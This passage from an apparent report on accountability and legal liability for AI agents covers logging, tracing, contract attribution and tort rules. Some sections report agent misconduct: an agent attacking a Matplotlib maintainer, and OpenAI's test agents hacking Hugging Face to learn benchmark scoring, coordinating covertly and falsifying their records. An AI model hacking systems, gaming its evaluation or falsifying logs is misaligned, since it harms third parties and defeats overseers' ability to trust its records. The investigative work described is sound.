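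Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, consider this a sound way to handle the first of three phases of accountability, in which someone supplies information. The parties then debate it, and finally somebody passes judgment. They argue that open systems need the debate because participants differ in what they know and which rules they follow. In their fictional example, a relief robot reaches earthquake victims late because of an obstacle that was not on its map. A supervisor questions the robot and learns that a rule prevented it from requesting a new map because its map was only two hours old. The supervisor changes the rule and postpones maintenance so that drones can map more often. Several drones then break down. The debate exposed a bad rule that a log of the robot's route would not have shown, but it did not guarantee a good remedy.

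### What a record must contain

An investigator who starts with an enquiry on the seller's server needs an unbroken connection from there to the design firm. Each entry in an agent's record should therefore include:

| Content | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Time, from a synchronised clock | The order of events across different companies' records |
| Action, target and result | What the agent did and whether it took effect |
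| Agent's identifier and software version | Which agent acted, and which others may have the same fault |
| Number of the delegation credential | Which user authorised the task, and within what limits |
| Task number, and the number of the task that triggered it | Whether another agent started the activity |
| Approvals and changes to settings | Which people could have prevented the harm |

The user's name can stay in a separate file, which the marketplace opens only when somebody has a reason to know it.

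How long to keep the record depends on its purpose. The marketplace could keep enquiries for 90 days and orders for as long as anybody can still sue over them. Once someone complains, it should preserve the relevant entries until the dispute is over. Keeping everything forever would make tracing easier, but the record of enquiries reveals what each firm is thinking of buying.

Few people should be able to read the log. The design firm could see everything about its own agent, and the small seller could see the entries about its site. Rival sellers should see nothing. The marketplace should also log its own staff's searches, since its sales department would find the data valuable.

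The agent must not be able to edit its own record. The marketplace can make tampering visible by adding a code to each entry:

code of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, code of entry *n* − 1),

where H is a one-way function. If somebody changes or removes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. The marketplace could still recalculate all the codes itself, so it should regularly give the latest one to an outsider.

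### Tracing the outage

Suppose the purchasing agent visited the small seller's own website on 2 June. The seller and the operator each hold part of the story:

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Operator | Agent no. 7 starts comparing prices, with the number of the design firm's credential |
| 14:02:00 | Seller | First enquiry, with the signature of the operator's platform |
| 14:02:01 | Seller | 61st enquiry |
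| 14:03:10 | Seller | The site stops responding |
| 14:05:20 | Operator | Agent no. 7 stops after 10,000 enquiries to the seller |

The seller identifies the operator from the signature. The operator searches its record for an agent that contacted this site at 14:02 and finds agent no. 7. The marketplace, which issued the credential, can match its number to the design firm.

The agent sent 10,000 enquiries in 200 seconds, or 3,000 a minute, which is 50 times the limit of 60. This is a breach, but that alone doesn't prove it caused the outage. The seller's record shows about 200 requests a minute from everyone else, and the site can handle 1,000, so it would have stayed online without the agent.

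The operator's record may also show why this happened. If an update on 1 June removed the pause between enquiries, that would support the firm's claim against the operator. All of this depends on the operator cooperating. The marketplace can admit only operators who agree to answer requests for records, but a seller on the open web may have to go to court to get them.

### When tracing is harder

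Better records would not identify a culprit among the 500 agents that each send 20 enquiries at once, because every firm stays within its limit. The missing element is a duty that covers the total, such as

C(marketplace, small seller, the seller states its capacity, total traffic from admitted agents stays below it).

The queue in the admission rule fulfils this duty for enquiries that pass through the marketplace.

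Task numbers are essential when one agent triggers another. Suppose the price-comparison agent floods the site while working for the purchasing agent. Its entry would contain the number of the purchasing agent's task, and an investigator could follow the numbers back to the firm. In a similar 2021 model from Baldoni and colleagues, an agent assembles its account from the accounts of the agents that did parts of the work, and each part can be traced to an agent that accepted responsibility for it. Task numbers can also expose loops, for example when a seller's agent answers every enquiry with a new offer and the buyer's agent answers every offer with a new enquiry. They don't help if agents affect one another only through prices, because the record shows the order of events but no direct link.

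Logs may also be missing. If the operator can't produce its entries for 14:02 to 14:05, the marketplace could presume that the operator's agents sent every enquiry carrying its signature. Otherwise, operators would benefit from losing their records. The operator should be able to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that someone stole its key.

Sometimes an agent's actions are well recorded but its owner is unknown. In early 2026, an agent with the account name MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because contributions had to come from people, according to press coverage in the AI Incident Database. The agent then published an 1,100-word attack on him.

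Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from public data on the code-sharing site GitHub, with help from a reader. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was running on its own, but the data did not identify its owner. He invited the owner to come forward, anonymously if necessary, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting it from one of the agent's accounts.

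Someone came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. This person had switched between models from several providers, so no company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh had no logs beyond GitHub's, so he could only estimate what had happened. On The Shamblog, he put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that its owner directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent.

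The owner was both user and operator in this case, and so held the records that could have settled the question. A host could have demanded those records if it knew the owner's identity. Even without knowing it, a host can suspend the account and preserve its data, which is why Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account.

### The Hugging Face investigation

A much larger reconstruction followed in the summer of 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had left extensive records, but records can help stop an attack only if someone checks them in time.

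Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they communicated through a message board. The report relies on a copy of that board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

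| Question | Finding | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack | The board and the transcripts | A few agents may be missing |
| How did they communicate? | They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board | 1.2 million board entries, many of them fragments of files | Some communication took place elsewhere |
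| Why did they join? | Mainly to learn how the benchmark scored them | The written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour | An AI model sorted the motives, and nobody checked its work closely |

Of those 100 agents, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the model assigned each agent one main motive, about 60% fell under the scoring system and 30% under solutions or transcripts. The agents produced this reasoning during the attack, so it is better evidence than an explanation they give later, but it may still not reflect what drove their behaviour.

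To check how complete their evidence was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of that activity. They also traced work from agent to agent and found that, in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that went back to a single coordinating agent.

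Agents had falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, so that the recorded command was not the one that had run. METR found only small, obvious tests of such falsification but could not rule out subtler ones. Some agents had also signed their messages cryptographically, which could show that two messages came from the same agent but did not link the agent to any person.

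The investigators could not read everything, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. OpenAI chose the period and could remove confidential material, though METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions unless the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The totals are therefore more trustworthy than the account of motives. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate its key findings.

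One company ran all of these agents, so it was clear whose they were. In an open marketplace, 1,200 agents could belong to 1,200 different users, and a small seller would not have six days inside the operator's offices or $400,000 worth of computing to trace them. It needs records that already link each agent to its user. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

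### Sanctions, appeals and banned users

Once the marketplace has traced a breach, it has to decide what to do. If expulsion were the only sanction, it would either ruin firms over small mistakes or, more likely, do nothing. A graded scheme might look like this:

| Sanction | When it applies | Effect | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A minor breach without damage, such as 70 enquiries in a minute | The firm receives the relevant entries | Six months without another breach |
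| Restriction | Repeated breaches, or one that causes damage | The agent may send only ten enquiries a minute | The firm explains the breach and the operator shows that it has fixed the fault |
| Suspension | The breaches continue, or the firm does not answer | The agent may not enter, but employees may still buy | The firm answers and the agent passes a new test |
| Expulsion | Deliberate or persistent breaches | Neither the firm nor any agent acting for it may trade | The firm may reapply after a year |

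The outage caused damage, so the marketplace would skip the warning and restrict the agent at once. Noriega and colleagues distinguish sanctions that follow automatically from those that depend on an enforcer's judgment. Restrictions should be automatic, but expulsion should require a human decision.

Sanctions don't compensate the small seller for lost sales. Cranefield and Oren take a list of remedies from research on public services. Besides sanctions, it includes correcting the error, paying compensation and guaranteeing that the failure will not happen again. The operator could provide that guarantee by capping enquiries in its software, so that its agents could no longer break their duty to limit them.

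The firm should be able to appeal to somebody who did not impose the sanction and should receive the entries on which it was based. It might argue that the marketplace identified the wrong agent, that the agent stayed within its limits, that the penalty is excessive or that the firm had no control. Baldoni and colleagues give the example of a bank teller who hands over money during a robbery and is not accountable for the loss. A firm whose credential a thief has used is in a similar position, unless it made the theft easy. A restriction should stay in force during the appeal because the agent may still be dangerous, but expulsion can usually wait if the agent is already suspended.

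A banned user can create a new agent in minutes, so banning the old agent's identifier achieves very little. The ban has to apply to the user, which is another reason to verify names before the first order. Even then, the owner of an expelled firm can register a new company. The marketplace can check whether a new firm shares a payment account or delivery address with an expelled one, but it should ask questions about a match rather than expel the new firm automatically, since two honest firms may share a building.

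The marketplace can also make it unprofitable for expelled users to return. Suppose an expelled buyer makes money by ordering goods and never paying. If every new user may owe at most €500 and must leave a deposit of €500, the buyer gains nothing from a new identity. To ease the burden on honest newcomers, the marketplace should refund the deposit after, say, ten paid orders and raise the limit gradually.

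Marketplaces could go further and share lists of expelled users. This would make it much harder for those users to move from one marketplace to the next. It would also spread the effects of a mistaken expulsion, so every marketplace that uses the list should have to remove a user from it as soon as that user wins an appeal.

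## When an agent's agreement binds its user

Tracing the order to the design firm does not settle whether the firm owes the supplier €28,000. A contract normally requires two parties who intend to agree on the same terms. Nobody at the firm intended to buy 200 chairs, and if the supplier's software accepted the order automatically, nobody at the supplier intended to sell them either.

Requiring each party to have actually intended the contract would undo most automated trade, so courts judge intention by what the parties say and do. If a buyer writes "200" while thinking "20", the contract is for 200, because the seller can only go by what it reads. But a seller who knows the buyer has made a mistake cannot hold the buyer to it, since the seller has no reason to believe the buyer agreed. Lawyers disagree about how to apply this rule and its exception when a program chose the number.

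### A letter or a representative

One theory treats the agent's message as the user's own statement, as if the user had posted a letter, which counts as sent even if it contains a typing error. English judges reasoned this way about machines in two cases that the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) cites in *Quoine v. B2C2*. In 1971, Lord Denning held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. In 2007, the High Court held insurers to policies that a program had issued within criteria they had set, even though they did not know of each policy.

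The other theory treats the agent as a representative with limited authority, like a human buyer. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says "I Agree," Who's Consenting?* presents this as the orthodox view in European law, under which an agent's click binds the user only if the agent has a mandate that is enforceable against third parties. A representative has actual authority to do what the principal has permitted, and apparent authority to do what the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe is permitted.

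The purchasing agent had actual authority to buy 20 chairs for at most €3,000. It might have had apparent authority to buy 200 if the firm had registered the agent as its buyer without stating a limit, or had paid for similar orders before. The agent could not have created that authority by claiming a €30,000 limit, because the supplier's belief in the agent's authority has to come from something the firm did.

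The theories give different results when the agent exceeds its authority and the firm has done nothing to mislead the supplier. Under the letter theory the firm pays, while under the authority theory there is no contract. A human representative who oversteps can usually be sued for claiming authority they lacked, but a program has no money. The authority theory therefore leaves the loss with the supplier, which did not choose the agent. This is a good reason to start from the letter theory, with an exception for suppliers that had some warning the agent was overstepping.

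### The American statute and its rule on errors

American law starts from the letter theory. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) as a model statute for the states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two electronic agents can make a contract that binds their users, even if nobody knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. The commissioners explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. They were writing about programs that follow preset instructions, but they foresaw programs that would learn from experience and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent to include them.

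Section 10 deals with changes and errors in messages between the parties:

1. If the parties agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors, and only one of them followed it, that party may avoid an error that the other would have caught by following it too.
2. An individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent may avoid its effect if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them.
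3. In all other cases, the contract and the general law of mistake apply.

The second rule protects a shopper who types 200 into a seller's order form, but not a firm whose own agent orders 200. The first rule is more promising for the firm, because one of the commissioners' examples is a buyer who orders 100 widgets and whose own computer system changes the order to 1,000. If the marketplace's terms required both sides to check every order against the agent's delegation credential, and only the supplier skipped the check, the firm could try to avoid the order. It would still have to persuade a court that the error arose in transmission, when the agent may have decided to order 200.

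If that argument fails, the firm has to rely on the law of mistake. It would need to show that it did not bear the risk of the mistake and that the supplier had reason to know of it.

### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Like the American commissioners, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. Article 5 prevents anyone from rejecting a contract merely because no person reviewed it.

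Under Article 7, an action is attributed first by any procedure the parties have agreed, including the rules of a platform that both have accepted. Without such a procedure, the action is "attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose". Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the chair purchase, this points to the design firm, even though the operator ran the software. The firm keeps any claim it has against the operator. An unexpected result does not change the attribution.

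A country can add article 8 if it wants a special rule for unexpected actions. The supplier then cannot rely on the order if two conditions hold:

- the firm could not reasonably have expected the order; and
- the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the firm did not expect it.

The firm may have trouble meeting the first condition, because anyone who knows that agents sometimes get quantities wrong might reasonably expect this to happen one day. However, UNCITRAL's account of the drafting helps the firm. It describes unexpected actions as outcomes that the party would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, had it known of them from the outset. Article 8 also covers programming errors and interference by outsiders, so it could help a firm whose agent was manipulated by a prompt injection, but it does not cover an employee's typing mistake.

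UNCITRAL made the article optional because existing contract law may already cover such cases, and a special rule could interfere with it. The text is a model law, so it has no effect until a country enacts it.

### Three versions of the €28,000 order

The result depends largely on what the supplier could see. In the first version, it receives an ordinary order for 200 chairs. In the second, the order comes with a credential limited to 20 chairs and €3,000, and a salesperson reads the credential and accepts the order anyway. In the third, there is no credential, but the supplier knows that the firm has eight employees and has never bought more than ten chairs at once.

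| Rule | Ordinary order | Supplier saw the limits | Supplier should have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter theory, with the law of mistake | The firm pays | The firm does not pay, because the supplier knew of the error | In the United States, the firm may escape if it did not bear the risk of the mistake. In Singapore, it must also show that the supplier acted unconscionably |
| Authority theory | The firm pays only if its own conduct made the agent appear authorised | The firm does not pay | The firm probably does not pay, because belief in the agent's authority was unreasonable |
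| UNCITRAL's model law with article 8 | The firm pays | The firm does not pay if it could not reasonably have expected the order | Same as when the supplier saw the limits |

The original facts are closest to the first version. The price of €140 per chair was ordinary, and a furniture supplier may well receive occasional orders for 200 chairs. Unless the supplier knew something about the firm that made the order look unusual, it had little reason to question it, and the firm will most likely have to pay.

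The second version is harder if the supplier's software received the credential and nobody read it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a message can count as received even if no individual is aware of it, but receipt doesn't prove that the supplier knew of the sender's mistake. Article 8 handles this case better because a supplier that accepts orders from agents can reasonably be expected to check their credentials. If the payment system hides the price limit from the supplier, as AP2 can, the quantity limit has to serve as the warning.

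When a thief uses the firm's credential to send a message, the message is more like a forgery than a mistake. The American statute attributes a message to the firm only if sending it was the firm's act. A reliable security procedure is evidence that it was, so the firm would need evidence of the theft.

### Quoine v. B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2 traded on it with a program designed by a Mr Boonen. The program normally based its prices on other orders on the exchange, but if there were too few, it offered to sell ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate.

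On 19 April 2017, Quoine's exchange had almost no orders because Quoine had failed to update several of its systems. Its software then closed the positions of two customers who had borrowed money to trade, and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, citing a term that made filled orders "irreversible".

Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had made a mistake. Four judges rejected this argument and one dissented (Fountain Court, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020). The majority gave two main reasons.

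First, at common law a mistake must concern a term of the contract. The programs on both sides had agreed on prices exactly as their designers intended. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that was a mistake about the circumstances rather than a term.

Second, B2C2 did not know of any mistake. Nobody on either side knew of the trades as they happened, so the judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the programs made the contracts. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

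Quoine had proposed asking instead whether the traders would have agreed to the sale if they had met on a trading floor just before it. The Singapore Court of Appeal called this test artificial, because the traders had chosen a way of dealing that gave nobody a chance to check the terms just before a sale.

The design firm has a better argument on the first point than Quoine's customers had, because quantity is a term of the contract and the purchasing agent did not do what the firm set it to do. The majority also described traders as content to accept what their algorithms did, at least while it stayed within "their programmed parameters". The firm could argue that its €3,000 budget was such a parameter. The supplier would answer that a sentence in an instruction, which the agent may misread, is not a parameter in the way a number in a trading program is.

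### Agents whose choices nobody wrote

The judges tied their test to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Looking at the programmer makes sense for these programs because the programmer decided in advance what they would do. An agent built on a language model has no equivalent person, because nobody at the developer, the operator or the design firm chose to order 200 chairs.

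Suppose the supplier also uses an agent, which records in its log that the order for 200 chairs is probably a mistake and then accepts it. No employee reads the log. Under a strict reading of *Quoine*, the supplier did not know about the mistake and can keep a sale that an honest salesperson would have questioned. Companies would then benefit from not reading their agents' logs.

Part of the test can still apply. A supplier that instructs its agent to accept orders above buyers' known limits has the kind of intention the judges were looking for. So does a manager who discovers that buyers' agents are adding zeros and leaves the selling agent running to profit from it, because the test covers knowledge gained at any time before the contract.

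For other cases, courts need a test that doesn't depend on finding a person who knew. They could treat what an agent has processed as known to its user, much as the law often treats an employee's knowledge as the employer's. *Algorithmic Contracts* reports that Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge in *Quoine*, would instead have allowed a court to set a contract aside if a reasonable person aware of the circumstances would have found it obvious that some fundamental error had occurred. The second condition in UNCITRAL's article 8 is similar. UNCITRAL also considered a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the matter to judges.

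Mance's test suits agents better, though it is less predictable. Most people would recognise a price 250 times too high as an error, but an order ten times larger than intended may look normal to a seller who doesn't know what the buyer wanted.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Companies are also responsible for what their agents tell customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy, set out on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel.

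In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of it against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

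The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving somebody false information on which they reasonably rely. The case therefore does not establish that a chatbot's promise forms a contract, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. It does show that a company can expect little sympathy if it blames its own software. The requirement of reasonable reliance also limits the result, much as the law of mistake would, so a customer whom the chatbot had promised free flights for life would probably have lost.

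Neither *Quoine* nor *Moffatt* involved an agent that chose what to buy. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity involves shopping agents, but it concerns access to a store, not whether a customer must pay for an agent's purchase.

### Protecting consumers from their own agents

Consumers are usually less able than a design firm to test an agent or negotiate with its operator. DECO (2025), a Portuguese consumer organisation, argues that people often do not know that an automated process has formed a contract, and calls for ways of giving explicit consent that suit digital services.

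European consumer law offers some protection, but it was written for human shoppers. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, notes that a consumer must explicitly acknowledge an obligation to pay, usually by pressing a button. It is unclear whether an agent can do this for the consumer, and agents that connect directly to a shop's software have no button to press. The uncertainty also affects sellers, because an online order does not bind the consumer if the seller breaks this rule.

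Consumers in the EU can also withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Someone whose agent ordered ten kettles could return them, usually paying the postage. But the right doesn't cover hotel rooms for fixed dates or goods made to order, and businesses don't have it. Busch suggests that shops may need to let agents withdraw through software as well as through the required withdrawal button. He would also consider requiring a person to confirm again for purchases above a certain value or for certain products.

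The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* go further. The institute is an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, so these rules bind nobody unless legislators or contracts adopt them. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), three parts bear on unwanted purchases:

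- **Control (article 6).** The supplier of the assistant must let consumers confirm or object to what it does, or opt out entirely.
- **Loyalty (articles 12 and 15).** These deal with the supplier's conflicts of interest and its duty to warn consumers about traders it knows to be a problem.
- **Attribution (article 22).** Consumers do not answer for every action of an assistant that departs from reasonable expectations.

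Article 22 could free a consumer from an order for 200 chairs, even though the same order would bind the design firm. At the institute's webinar, law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether this is fair to traders who deal with an unpredictable assistant. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some of the rules might be so rigid that they hold back innovation.

### The seller's case for certainty

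A supplier cannot see the instructions that a buyer gave its agent. If those instructions could cancel a sale, the supplier would have to phone the buyer to confirm every automated order before cutting wood or booking a lorry.

Easy cancellation also invites abuse. Suppose the firm really wanted 200 chairs at €140, and the price falls to €110 a week later. The firm would save €6,000 by blaming its agent, cancelling the order and buying again. If the price rose instead, it would keep the chairs. The supplier could disprove the firm's claim with a signed record of the instruction, made before the order, but it would have to find out that such a record existed and obtain it.

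These concerns justify holding businesses to orders that look normal. They are weaker where a seller ignored a credential it had, because checking two numbers takes almost no effort. They are also weaker against consumers in Europe, since online shops there already include the cost of returns in their prices. Where a cancellation right would cost sellers a lot, as with hotel rooms, a confirmation before the purchase is fairer than a refund afterwards. Yan's experiment with approval requests showed that confirmation has limits too, so it works best for the few purchases large enough to deserve attention.

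### What the marketplace should put in its terms

UNCITRAL gives priority to procedures that the parties have agreed, so a host can answer many of these questions before anybody places an order. *Quoine* is also a warning to hosts. The exchange had promised that filled orders were irreversible without reserving any exception for errors. It argued that the term applied only to users, but the judges applied it to the exchange as well and refused to read in a power to cancel. The chair marketplace could use the following clauses, whose numbers are illustrative:

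1. **Attribution.** An order that an agent places with a valid credential is the user's order, whether or not a person reviewed it.
2. **Limits.** A supplier must check the credential and may not rely on an order that exceeds it. Instructions that the supplier could not see do not affect the sale.
3. **Suspicious orders.** If an order is more than five times the user's largest previous one, or the price differs from the usual price by more than half, the sale is not final until a person at the user confirms it.
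4. **Errors.** A user may cancel an order that its agent placed by mistake within one working day, if it produces a record of the instruction from before the order. It must return the goods unused and pay the supplier's reasonable costs. After that, the order is final unless the law provides otherwise.
5. **Sellers' agents.** A supplier answers for what its agent tells buyers, unless a reasonable buyer would have recognised the statement as an error.
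6. **Reversals.** The marketplace may reverse a sale only under clauses 2 to 4 or after a fault in its own systems. Either side may ask an independent person to review the decision.
7. **Consumers.** Nothing in these terms reduces a consumer's legal rights.

The second clause would free the firm from the €28,000 order if its credential contained the limits it gave the agent. If the firm had set no limits, the third clause would probably still apply to the order, provided the firm had bought from the marketplace before. A new user has no previous orders for comparison, so it has to rely on the €5,000 default ceiling in the admission rule. If the firm cancelled under the fourth clause after the supplier had spent €600 on delivery, the firm would owe €600.

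Where the American act applies, the host's clauses cannot remove an individual's right to correct an error under section 10 or exclude the law of mistake, even if the parties agree to them. The clauses also cover only sales in the marketplace, so the default rules apply if the agent orders from a supplier's own website.

Hosts may soon have standard contract terms to work from. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, a project with UNCITRAL that runs until March 2027, aims to produce clauses for sales to consumers and businesses, including terms that a platform could adopt for all its users.

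## Who pays when an agent harms someone else

A marketplace's terms can settle the dispute over the 200 chairs because the firm and the supplier both accepted them. The small seller whose website went offline had no agreement with the design firm, the operator or the developer, so its claim for €40,000 depends mainly on tort law. A court will order payment only if a rule covers both what the agent did and the seller's kind of loss.

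### When the only loss is money

The outage injured nobody and damaged no property, but the seller lost an afternoon of trade. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and many legal systems do not make a careless person pay for it. Judges worry that liability would have no limit, since one mistake can interrupt the business of thousands of strangers.

In the 1972 English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin*, workmen cut the power cable to a steelworks. The Court of Appeal awarded the owner compensation for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but nothing for four further batches that the works could not melt while the power was off. The small seller's lost sales resemble those four batches. In 2019 the California Supreme Court likewise rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the area.

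Other countries have different rules. Section 823 of the German Civil Code protects life, health, property and certain other rights, but not income as such, so a German seller would normally have to show more than carelessness, such as a direct interference with its business or the breach of a statute meant to protect it. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, and makes no exception for financial loss. A seller could therefore recover €40,000 for an outage in France and nothing for the same outage in Germany.

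An American seller may be able to avoid the rule by claiming trespass to chattels, or interference with someone's movable property, including a computer. In 2000 a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge, an auction-comparison site, to stop sending eBay automated requests, which had reached about 100,000 a day. The California Supreme Court later held, in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), that such a claim requires actual or threatened harm to the computer or its operation. A seller whose website stopped responding should meet that test. But trespass also requires that the defendant intended the contact. The design firm wanted its agent to visit sellers' sites, but not 10,000 times, and a court could decide either way on whether it had the required intent.

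Even a successful claim may bring in less than €40,000. Courts compensate lost profit, so if the seller still has the unsold goods and can sell them later, its loss is smaller than the value of the sales it missed.

A contract avoids most of these difficulties, because contract damages ordinarily include lost profit. If the marketplace's terms made the firm owe the small seller a direct duty to limit its enquiries, the seller could sue for breach.

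### Four rules applied to the outage

Without a contract, the seller's most ordinary claim is negligence. It has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. American courts sometimes express reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

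where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it would have reduced the probability of an accident, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a cap on enquiries would cost the operator €2,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a €40,000 outage from 10% to 1%. The cap would prevent an expected loss of 9% × €40,000 = €3,600 a year, so the operator was careless to leave it out. Paying someone at the design firm €10,000 a year to watch the agent would cost more than the expected loss it could prevent, so the firm was probably not careless. The seller would have to work out which company to sue, and the evidence is mostly in the operator's files. The defendant could also argue that any sensible website limits its visitors. If a court put 25% of the fault on the seller for having no limit, the award would fall from €40,000 to €30,000.

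The example also shows that negligence liability does not cover every loss. Even with the cap, there is a 1% chance of an outage, and if one happens, the seller bears the loss because nobody was careless. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. The answer depends on the size of the remaining risk, which is still poorly known for agents that devise their own methods.

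Under vicarious liability, the seller would not have to find a careless engineer, because the design firm would be liable for its agent as it would be for an employee. Courts or legislators would first have to extend the doctrine to software. Even then, the firm would owe only what a careless employee would owe, which may not include the seller's lost sales.

If the developer were strictly liable, the seller would only have to prove that the developer's system caused the outage. The developer would also pay for the remaining 1%, an expected €400 a year in the example. If users are unwilling to pay €400 more for the agent, the developer will stop offering it, which is the right result because the agent was worth less than the damage it did. Negligence does not have this effect, because a careful developer pays nothing however many agents it releases. But outside product cases, American courts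 largely reserve strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and comparing chair prices would be hard to classify as one. Making developers strictly liable would therefore require a new statute in most cases.

Product liability is narrower because the seller must also prove a defect. A missing pause between enquiries would be a plausible defect, particularly if other agents of the same version flooded other sites. A single unexplained mistake would be much weaker evidence. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product, and they generally reject product claims for financial loss without injury or property damage.

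| Rule | What the seller must prove | Who pays | Care it encourages | Gap in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, carelessness, causation and a recoverable loss | Whoever was careless, here probably the operator | Precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent | Harm that happens despite reasonable care, and usually lost sales |
| Vicarious liability of the user | The agent acted for the firm, and the act would be a wrong if an employee did it | The design firm | Choosing, limiting and supervising the agent | No settled application to software, and lost sales only if an employee would owe them |
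| Strict liability of the developer | The developer's system caused the harm | The developer | Safer models, and fewer releases of risky ones | Needs a statute in most cases, which may leave out lost sales |
| Product liability | A defect, causation and a recoverable loss | The maker of the agent or of a faulty component | Safer design, testing, warnings and updates | A single bad choice may not prove a defect, and lost sales do not count |

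So the seller's main obstacle is the kind of loss it suffered, more than the choice of defendant. If the flood had destroyed a server, or if the agent had been controlling a forklift and run someone over, all four rules would be much more useful to the claimant.

### American statutes, bills and agencies

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that this would work better than new rules. Eastland also reports that few precedents show who owes damages for a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. The outcomes of lawsuits under this approach are therefore quite uncertain.

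The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has taken the clearest position of any federal agency. At an event on 25 September 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, compared agents to tools and said that nobody asks what to do about a tool when it does what someone told it to. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson also criticised language that makes agents sound like people, because companies can use it to shield themselves. In *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), PYMNTS interprets the speech as a warning to businesses that use agents.

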